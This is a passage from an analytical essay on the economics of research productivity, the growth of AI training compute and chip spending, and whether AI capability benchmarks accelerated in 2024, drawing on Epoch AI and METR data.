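If growth in research effort halves, the rate of progress eventually halves too, to 17.5 percent a year, but the first half of that decline takes almost twelve years. After ten years, chips would be 21 times as dense as at the start, compared with 33 times without the change. A forecaster who halved the rate of progress immediately would have predicted less than a 6-fold increase.

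The adjustment is slow because chip research grew slowly compared with, for example, solar panel production. The faster the input grows, the sooner recent effort outweighs all earlier effort. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) apply the same equation to an input that grows much faster and put the half-life of the adjustment at months.

If every company instead halved its research budget once and then went back to increasing it by 7 percent a year, density growth would drop to 17.5 percent immediately, then recover to 23 percent after ten years and 28 percent after twenty.

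The Soft Machines blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that the unsustainable growth of chip research must have played a large part in the recent slowdown in computing power. Slower growth in research effort may have contributed, but alone it would bend the trend gradually, over a decade or more. A sharp bend within two or three years would need a cut in research or a different cause, such as a physical limit.

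In Jones's model, long-run growth depends on population growth, since the share of people who do research can't rise forever. Chip research has grown faster than the workforce for decades, but it can do so only by employing a growing share of workers.

### What counts as effort?

The factor of 18 depends on whose research is included. With a narrower definition that weights each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, Bloom and colleagues get a factor of 8. The broadest definition in their robustness checks gives 26. These two factors correspond to values of b between about 0.14 and 0.22. Counting only Intel gives a factor of 347, but this mostly reflects the growth of Intel itself, which did 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

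Dividing by wages may also overstate the growth in research effort. The pool of graduates has expanded, so the average graduate today may be less able than in 1971. If so, the wage of an equally able researcher has risen more than the average wage, and the money bought less talent than the calculation implies. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report similar results when they divide by GDP per person instead.

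In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) tried to measure the effect for the whole American economy, where the share of the workforce in research tripled after 1960. They compared the earnings of people who moved into or out of research with those of people who stayed, to get some idea of how the marginal researcher differs from the average one. Their model implies that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. This decline should stop once the share of researchers stops rising. Allowing for this makes their predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high.

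As an illustration, a fall of 49 percent over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year. If ability fell at that rate in chip research, true effort grew 5.6 percent a year instead of 6.8, which would make b 0.16. Other errors understate the growth of effort. For example, dividing research spending by wages misses the fall in the price of the computers that chip designers use. A dollar of research bought far more computing in 2014 than in 1971.

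These corrections mainly affect the timing of the bend. As long as the ideas equation holds, halving the growth of true effort halves long-run progress whatever the value of b. But if l is 0.75, a value Bloom and colleagues use as a check, the halfway point in the example comes after about fifteen years instead of twelve.

### Harder by what standard?

Some critics think research productivity appears to decline only because people expect exponential growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that after 25 doublings, the next one takes a chip from 32 million times its original density to 64 million times. Unsurprisingly, this takes more people than the first doubling did.

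The arithmetic supports the objection. At 35 percent a year, density rose about 3.4-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If we measured output by the number of transistors *added* to a chip each year, research productivity would have risen by a factor of about 190,000. Bloom and colleagues concede that their definition of an idea is convenient, and that they might more accurately have asked in their title whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

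But this dispute is about what "harder" means, and the forecast in the table doesn't depend on it. If we measured chips by the number of transistors along one edge instead of the number per area, technology would have grown 17.5 percent a year and b would be 0.4, but halving the growth of effort would still halve the rate of progress, and the slowdown would take just as long. Whether density will keep doubling every two years depends on its percentage growth, however large the absolute gains are.

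### Does effort cause progress or follow it?

A more serious problem is that the chip data can't test the claim about bends. Bloom and colleagues assumed steady progress of 35 percent a year rather than measuring it year by year, and b is the ratio of two average growth rates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the "naive" method in *Estimating Idea Production* and describe it as suitable for rough estimates. As with Sahal's identity, any steadily growing input would have given an equally neat answer.

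Statistical methods that use the yearly ups and downs don't solve this. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research should at least predict progress better than an equation in which l is zero and effort has no effect. They report that often no measure passes this test. When both series are smooth or noisy, they contain too little information to detect an effect, so the failure doesn't show that research has none. But the link between effort and progress then rests largely on theory and on engineering evidence of what researchers did.

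Companies may also hire more researchers when a discovery elsewhere, in materials science for example, makes better chips possible. Bloom and colleagues note that such outside help would make research look more productive, so it can't explain the decline they found. Outside discoveries still matter for forecasts, just as the exogenous trend does for production. If they contributed 15 of the 35 percentage points of annual progress, halving the growth of companies' effort would eventually slow progress to 25 percent a year, rather than the 17.5 percent expected if effort drove all of it.

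What's missing for chips is an equivalent of the wartime orders, an event that changed research effort for reasons unrelated to technical opportunity.

Two newer studies of American companies dispute the wider claim about ideas. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used census records on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how much a company's output rises when its accumulated research grows by 1 percent. They found that this figure has risen substantially, and that the return on an extra dollar of research has roughly doubled since the 1970s. They also ask why managers kept raising research budgets if research was becoming much less productive.

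Ando and colleagues' measure is closer to technical returns than research productivity is, because it concerns a proportional increase in the input. But it uses revenue rather than technology as the output, and a company's revenue also grows when it takes customers from a rival. They conclude that new products now make rivals' products obsolete sooner. Returns to each company can therefore rise even while the industry needs more research for the same progress.

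*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all American companies over 45 years. Patents per unit of research increased, and the relationship between a company's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. The growth that remained after accounting for patents declined. In production terms, this looks like a fall in the exogenous trend, with no fall in the returns to the input. Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, but if Fort and colleagues are right, the economy-wide b of 3.4 is too high, because it was estimated by attributing to research a slowdown that came from somewhere else. Neither study measures chip density, so neither contradicts the finding that steady progress in chips came with an 18-fold rise in effort.

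### Why production can stand in for research

Production and research usually grow together because sales pay for research and the prospect of more sales makes it worthwhile. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen argued the second point for chemicals. In the model of Ando and colleagues, a profit-maximising company raises research spending in proportion to revenue if interest rates, the price of research and the rate of obsolescence stay the same.

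This is enough to produce an experience curve even if companies learn nothing from making chips. Suppose they spend a fixed share of revenue on research, and the price per transistor falls as fast as density rises. If the number of transistors made grows 42 percent a year and the price falls 35 percent, revenue grows 7 percent, and so does research. With l/b equal to 5, research growth of 7 percent produces the 35 percent fall in price. A plot of price against cumulative production would show a straight line with a Wright exponent of 35/42, or 0.83.

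In general, the exponent would be (l/b) / (1 + l/b). Lafond, Bailey and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.85 for transistors. The calculated and measured exponents match closely partly by luck, since density and price don't move exactly together and the calculation ignores rising wages. But the match shows that Wright's law and the ideas equation can describe the same industry without conflict.

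Even if production is only a stand-in for research effort, its growth can still bend the cost trend as long as research follows production. The two inputs give different forecasts when revenue and production diverge. If a price war cuts prices by 20 percent and sales rise by only 10 percent, revenue falls by 12 percent. Wright's law then predicts faster progress because companies are making more, while the ideas equation predicts slower progress if they cut research in line with revenue. The recent glut of solar panels, in which output rose while manufacturers lost heavily, could test these forecasts if research budgets fell along with profits.

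## AI compute: separating growth in spending from better chips

Chips are an input to AI, and companies train AI models on thousands of them at once. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown much faster than chips have improved, mostly because companies have spent more on training.

According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, training compute for the largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Price-performance, the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023.

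### Money, better chips and longer runs

Compute equals spending multiplied by price-performance, so their growth factors multiply and the logarithms of those factors add. Each factor's share of the growth is its share of the summed logarithms.

| | Growth factor per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5 | 1.25 | 76% |
| Price-performance | 1.49 | 0.40 | 24% |
| Both together | 5.2 | 1.65 | 100% |

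The product is slightly above the measured factor of 5 because the series cover different years and models. About three quarters of the growth comes from higher spending. In Epoch AI's data, the 90 percent interval for price-performance growth is 36 to 66 percent a year, which puts spending's share between 71 and 80 percent.

An older analysis by Epoch AI instead uses physical quantities to split the growth in training compute for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips per training run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for 33 percent and faster chips for 27 percent. Longer runs count as growth in spending, because a six-month run uses twice as many chip-hours as a three-month run on the same machines.

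Longer training runs also explain why the cost of training has risen faster than the cost of the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the hardware cost of the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year between 2019 and 2025. This cost is the purchase price, which doesn't depend on how long a run lasts. Multiplying by 1.53 for longer runs gives 2.9, close to the 2.8 a year implied by Cottier and Rahman's *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (2024).

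If spending on training grew only as fast as the world economy, about 3 percent a year, while chips kept improving by 49 percent a year, compute would grow by a factor of 1.53 a year. It would double every 20 months, compared with about every 5 months now. Over five years it would grow 8-fold instead of 3,000-fold.

Recent data on training compute are sparse because companies have mostly stopped publishing the figures. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. From GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, to Grok 4, training compute grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year, near the bottom of Epoch's range of 4 to 6.

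### Bends in the record since 2010

Until about 2010, training compute roughly kept pace with Moore's law. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) examined 123 notable models and found that training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months from then until 2022. Its yearly growth rose from a factor of 1.5 to 4.3.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from 2018, estimated that the computing used to train the largest AI models had grown by about a factor of 10 a year since 2012. It attributed this mainly to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Chips themselves did not suddenly start improving that fast. AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, was trained on two graphics chips in less than a week. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 chips.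 Switching to graphics chips did buy more computing per dollar, but such a switch happens only once, so it can explain a jump but not a decade of faster growth.

Technical progress contributed to this bend indirectly, by making it worthwhile to spend more. Until researchers learned to divide the work among many chips, buying a hundred more added little.

Growth in the compute used to train the largest models slowed again around 2018. A 2024 analysis by Epoch AI found that compute for the ten largest models at any time grew by a factor of 6.9 a year in data up to mid-2020, but by only 4.2 a year after 2018. This is a drop of 0.50 in the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. Better chips contribute only 0.3 to 0.4 a year, so even if chips had stopped improving, the number of chips or the length of training runs must also have grown more slowly. Epoch tentatively suggests that early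 experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, which cost more and take longer to build.

Part of this bend may be a jump in compute rather than a change in its growth rate. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017, used exceptional amounts of compute because they generated their own training data by playing. Epoch left them out. Including them lowers growth after 2018 to a factor of 3.3 and makes earlier growth look faster. In 2021, the analyst Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier.

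The most recent bend is in sales of AI chips. The computing power sold each quarter grew by a factor of about 6 in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch's quarterly figures let us split this growth, too, into spending and price-performance. The last row converts nine months of growth to a yearly rate.

| Period | Computing power sold | Spending | Price-performance | Spending's share of growth |
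|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2023 to first quarter 2024 | ×6.1 | ×5.9 | ×1.03 | 98% |
| First quarter 2024 to first quarter 2025 | ×3.2 | ×1.9 | ×1.7 | 54% |
| First to last quarter of 2025 | ×2.6 | ×1.6 | ×1.6 | 49% |

Slower growth in spending accounts for the whole slowdown. Price-performance improved faster over the same period, which offset more than a third of the loss. The table shows that the three-quarters share is an average over several years. By 2025 better chips contributed about half of the growth across the industry, although the companies that train the largest models were still raising their spending much faster than the industry as a whole.

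Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia starts selling Rubin, its next generation of chips.

### Why price-performance moves in steps

An AI chip's design doesn't change once it is on sale, and its price falls little. Nvidia's H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Average price-performance therefore improves mainly when buyers move to a new generation. It rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while the H100 and the similar H200 dominated sales. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, offered 1.7 to 2.3 times as much performance per dollar. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20 percent at the end of 2024 to 79 percent a year later, and average price-performance roughly doubled each year as buyers switched.

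Export policy contributed to the rise in price-performance during 2025. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules, offered a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for 11 percent of spending in early 2025 but no longer appeared in the sales data by the end of the year. Excluding it from the calculation reduces the year's rise by about a quarter.

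Prices can also diverge from costs, as they did for solar panels. Epoch uses sale prices for Nvidia's chips, which include Nvidia's margin, but for Google's and Amazon's chips it uses what those companies pay their manufacturers. Measured this way, one of Google's chips gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best, but some of that gap is Nvidia's profit. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, competition that cut the price to $20,000 would double performance per dollar once, without any technical progress.

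Scarcity has kept such competition weak. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that record capital spending was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so renters got about 23 percent less chip time per dollar even though the technology was improving. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still reported that demand exceeded supply.

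Some of the scarcity is in memory. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, rose from 52 percent of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If memory makers catch up with demand, chip prices could fall faster than the underlying technology improves, as solar panel prices did when the polysilicon shortage ended.

### Do AI chips follow Wright's law?

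There is little direct evidence. ARK Invest, an investment firm, fitted Wright's law to AI hardware and found that cost fell 37.5 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.68. It pieced the data together from industry estimates, product documents and Nvidia's accounts.

ARK measured production in computing performance instead of chips, and this by itself helps produce an experience curve. Suppose Nvidia sold the same number of chips every year at the same price, and each year's chips were faster. Cumulative computing power would rise and its cost per unit would fall, even if production had no effect on chip design.

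A rough check gives a lower learning rate. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. Price-performance has grown by a factor of 1.35 a year in Epoch's older series and 1.49 in the newer one. By Sahal's identity, these figures imply a learning rate between 22 and 28 percent, though any two steady trends would yield a learning rate this way.

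The 2023 boom looks like a better test of Wright's law against the calendar rule. Demand surged because of ChatGPT, not because chips had become cheaper, much as wartime orders surged because of the war. Growth was also uneven, which such a test requires. Yet price-performance barely changed while sales grew sixfold, then improved quickly after sales growth slowed.

That is the opposite of what we would expect from Wright's law, but it is weak evidence against the law. Chips take years to design, so work on Blackwell was probably well under way before the boom, and higher profit margins may have hidden any fall in production costs. The data also cover only three years and one change of chip generation.

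The earlier calculation assumed that spending grows only 3 percent a year. If production drives improvement, chips would also get better more slowly in that case, because companies would buy fewer of them. The computing power sold grows at the rate of spending growth s plus price-performance growth m, so with no outside progress Wright's law gives m = w × (s + m). At the learning rates above, price-performance would eventually improve by only 2 to 3 percent a year. This is surely too pessimistic, since chips improved for decades before anyone designed them for AI, but 49 percent a year may be too optimistic.

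### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Most AI chips go into data centres that a few cloud companies own. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the capital spending of the largest ones at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Other totals for 2026 are somewhat lower, depending on which companies and fiscal years they include. FactSet (2026) expected more than $690 billion from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 rose during the year, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

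OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from such companies. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on it in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth at a factor of 4 a year for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI.

Both companies have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. On a logarithmic scale, about a fifth of OpenAI's growth came from its rising share. This source of growth is limited. The two companies together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and they would use about 80 percent within five years if their annual growth factor stayed a third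 higher than the world's.

### Limits on money, power, chips and time

Capital spending at the five cloud companies has grown about 70 percent a year since 2023, while the cash their businesses generate has grown 23 percent. Epoch AI calculated that, on those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Further growth in spending would then depend on savings, loans or new shares. By that quarter, Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia had sold bonds, according to The Decoder.

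Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, a separate company borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of the debt. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75 percent interest, while the unguaranteed portion pays 8.5 percent.

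Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But the guarantees expose suppliers to the same risk as their customers, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt both at once. The Information argues instead that capital, not chips, is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt of data centre capacity and a possible total of $7 trillion by 2030.

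Power and construction limit how quickly money turns into compute. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. According to Epoch AI, the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024 (*AI data centers*), and the record computing capacity every seven months. More efficient chips explain the difference. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes Hyperion, record computing capacity will by then be doubling about every 11 months instead of every seven.

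In 2025, the bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. When many companies bid for a limited supply, some of the extra money raises prices instead of output. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes this effect by making computing power more expensive as the world invests faster. Physical limits are further off. The same model allows for hardware about 100,000 times as cost-effective as today's, a level it would take 29 years to reach if it improved by 49 percent a year.

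Training runs can't keep getting longer either, because a run uses the chips and algorithms available when it starts. If a run must finish on a given date and lasts T years, its technology is T years old by the end. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r, the run's result is proportional to T × e^(−rT), which is highest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips by 1.35, which makes r about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months. Runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 and would reach that length around May 2027, give or take two years.

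If training runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5. Developers could avoid this slowdown by spending the same money on more chips for a shorter time, but they would need larger clusters sooner and would again face limits on power and chip supply.

### Will the growth last until 2030?

In 2022, Lohn and Musser judged the growth of compute unsustainable and thought a slowdown might already have begun (cited in Sevilla and colleagues). But GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which followed in 2023, used about as much compute as growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-3 would have produced.

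There is also room for more growth. The five best-resourced AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their revenue is rising too. OpenAI's annualized revenue, for example, rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). According to Epoch's dashboard, current trends "appear set to continue through 2030".

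Epoch was more doubtful in its own May 2026 newsletter. Once the leading developers can no longer raise their share of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, capital spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year to keep that total growing fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of world output. That could happen only if AI had already made the economy grow much faster. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise consider it plausible that data or energy bottlenecks will slow progress before 2030, but also that progress will continue or accelerate.

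The forecasts that Vanguard collects show a sharper slowdown, with capital spending nearly flat at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The computing power added each year would then grow only as fast as price-performance. By the earlier equation for cumulative production, growth in the world's total computing power would fall from a factor of 2.5 a year to 1.9 after one year and 1.7 after two, ignoring chips that wear out. Analysts raised their 2026 forecast by half in six months, so the forecast of flat spending is not very reliable.

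Rapid growth in training compute through 2027 seems likely, because companies have already arranged much of the money and many of the sites. Fivefold growth every year until 2030 seems unlikely unless an economic boom pays for it. Large data centres take about two years to build, so if investors began to slow their funding, growth in capital spending would slow well before growth in training compute did.

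## The 2024 acceleration in AI capability scores: more input or better returns

In 2024, AI models' scores on capability tests began to rise about twice as fast, although the compute used to train the largest models kept growing at roughly the same rate. Either each proportional increase in training compute started to produce more progress, or some other input started to grow faster.

### Two scales for AI capability

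The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025).

Indices of this kind assume that a model's chance of solving a problem follows a logistic curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − d)))

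Here θ is the model's ability, d is the problem's difficulty, and k measures how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. On a given problem, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If ten points raise a model's success rate from 50 to 91 percent, the next ten raise it to 99 percent. If ability rises in a straight line over time, the odds of success on any given problem grow by a fixed percentage each year.

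The other main measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50 percent. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a logistic curve to each agent's success rate by task length. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours and 17 minutes of human working time, though agents usually finish such tasks much faster. When the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic axis against time, a straight line means a constant doubling time.

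### A jump and a steeper slope

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a bend in four measures: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon, a combined score on mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning programming. Epoch fitted eight curves to each. One was a straight line, one allowed a break, and one used separate lines for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and for all others. The remaining five were smooth curves that steepen over time.

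Epoch compared the curves with hindcasts, scoring the errors mainly over the six months after each forecast. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models forecast best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than of its exact rate. The test also favored the separate lines somewhat, because Epoch already knew which kind of model had mattered.

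WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily go undetected.

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the record score rose by 14 index points a year among reasoning models and 6 among other models. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the slower pace. The best scores at various dates show both the jump and the faster pace that followed.

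| Period | Best score at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | 126.2 to 130.0 | 3 |
| June to December 2024 | 130.0 to 142.7 | 26 |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 142.7 to 155.1 | 13 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 155.1 to 162.5 | 15 |

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI dated the bend to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The date is probably this early because the method required the old and new lines to meet, so the new line had to start before the jump to reach the higher level after it. If we extend the lines of the newer estimate, they cross in about February 2024.

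Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 197 days over the whole record but 131 days for models since 2023. The first figure includes the recent models, so comparing the two understates the change. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

Part of the acceleration could come from the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than those taking two minutes. A model can therefore raise its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models went from about 5 to 30 minutes between March 2023 and October 2024, so the scale may exaggerate their progress in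 2024. This effect can't explain the fast doubling in 2025, when horizons rose from half an hour to nearly five hours. But METR warns that most of its longer tasks have only estimated human times, and that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the 2025 acceleration.

### The returns to total training compute

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Each tenfold increase in compute came with a gain of about 9 points when the index rose 6 points a year, and comes with 20 now that it rises 14 points a year. A plot of the index against compute therefore bends as much as a plot against time. If returns had not changed, compute would have had to grow more than 40-fold a year to produce the new pace.

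Individual models show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released nearly two and a half years after GPT-4, used about three times as much training compute. It scores 24 points higher. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is very uncertain, ranging from about the same as GPT-4 to ten times as much, but even tenfold growth over that period would have been slow by the industry's standards.

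Growth in total training compute therefore doesn't explain the bend. But one part of that total could have grown rapidly, and the total excludes the compute that a model uses after training.

### Reinforcement learning from a small base

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning works best for problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Until 2024, pre-training used nearly all of the compute.

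Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek come close to a controlled comparison. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Less than a month later, it released R1, which added much more reinforcement learning to the same base model. Epoch estimates that the extra training raised total training compute by only 18 percent but increased the compute used after pre-training about sixfold. The index score rose from 133.1 to 139.7, about a year's progress at the old pace. At the old returns to total compute, 18 percent more compute would have raised the score by about 0.6 points.

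Reinforcement learning can keep progress fast for a while even if total compute grows no faster than before. Suppose a developer's total compute grows fivefold a year, and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1 to 50 percent over two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows about 35-fold a year, while compute for pre-training still grows 3.5-fold. Once the share levels off, both grow fivefold a year.

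If this explains the acceleration, the fast pace is temporary. The scores jump over a few years and stay higher than they would have been, but then return to their normal rate of growth. The fast pace could end quickly. Epoch estimates that reinforcement learning used about 10 percent as much compute as pre-training for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), and between 10 and 100 percent as much for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025).

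### More compute per answer

Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, because they generate a long text before giving a result. This compute, called inference compute, doesn't count towards training compute.

OpenAI sells some of its models in a more expensive Pro version that uses more compute on each answer. In Epoch's index, GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points more than GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points more than GPT-5.5. The Pro versions improved by about 16 points a year from o3-pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, and the standard versions improved by about 11 points a year from o3 to GPT-5.5. Extra compute per answer therefore seems to have sped up improvement in 2025 and 2026, but the standard versions still improved nearly twice as fast as models did before the 2024 acceleration. This comparison leaves out any increase in the compute that the standard versions use, so it probably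 understates the effect of extra compute.

This source of progress should fade too. If each extra point takes a fixed percentage increase in compute per answer, the cost per answer grows exponentially as scores rise steadily. Cheaper chips can offset some of the increase, and users will pay more for answers to valuable problems, but the cost can't keep growing faster than the value of the answers.

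### Better methods

Better training methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields. Epoch's calculation of the best length for a training run assumed that this efficiency triples each year. With fivefold annual growth in compute, "effective compute", the product of the two, grows 15-fold a year. For algorithmic efficiency alone to explain the bend, it would have had to start improving about 100-fold a year.

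A single discovery could improve efficiency that much once, and the DeepSeek comparison suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning was such a discovery. For scores to keep rising at the faster rate after that jump, researchers would have to keep making discoveries faster than they used to, or keep increasing the compute that makes the first one useful. Once compute for reinforcement learning and for generating answers stops catching up, only faster discovery would make the speed-up last.

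We can't cleanly divide the bend among these causes because, as Epoch points out, more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. The same collinearity makes it hard to separate the effects of production and time in experience curves. Any estimate I gave of the exact split would have a wide margin of error, but reinforcement learning likely played a large role, judging by the DeepSeek models.

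### Do the tests resemble the training?

The three measures that sped up focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Developers can train on very similar problems. METR notes that anything a computer can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to build a test that doesn't overestimate real-world performance. The scores could therefore have sped up more than general ability did.

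METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on judgment than on programming. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

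These results concern the level of ability, which can be low even while it improves quickly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers some evidence about how fast ability is improving by comparing horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the pattern holds, the benchmark trend could stay steep for years while the usefulness of AI in messier work improves more slowly.

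### Did the old pace return in 2026?

Some forecasters who credited reinforcement learning for the acceleration expected progress to start slowing in 2026 and return to its old pace by 2027. The index did not slow in the first half of 2026, when the best score rose at 15 points a year. No model then set a new record between 9 June and mid-August. Including those two months, the best score rose at about 11 points a year from December 2025, still almost twice the old pace. By mid-August, it was about 2 points below Epoch AI's trend line but within the 90 percent prediction interval.

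These figures are evidence against a return to the old pace by the summer of 2026. They don't rule out a slowdown in 2027, and they can't show whether reinforcement learning could still grow or other sources of progress had taken over.

The time horizon is less useful for this check because models have outgrown METR's older tasks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a record horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Extending the old trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that by early March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. At the old doubling time of 210 days, models would have reached 12 hours in late August.

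The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old pace implied about 6 hours for February, so this measurement alone doesn't rule out that pace. In May, METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small modelling choices also matter more near the limit of the test. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

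### AI as research labour

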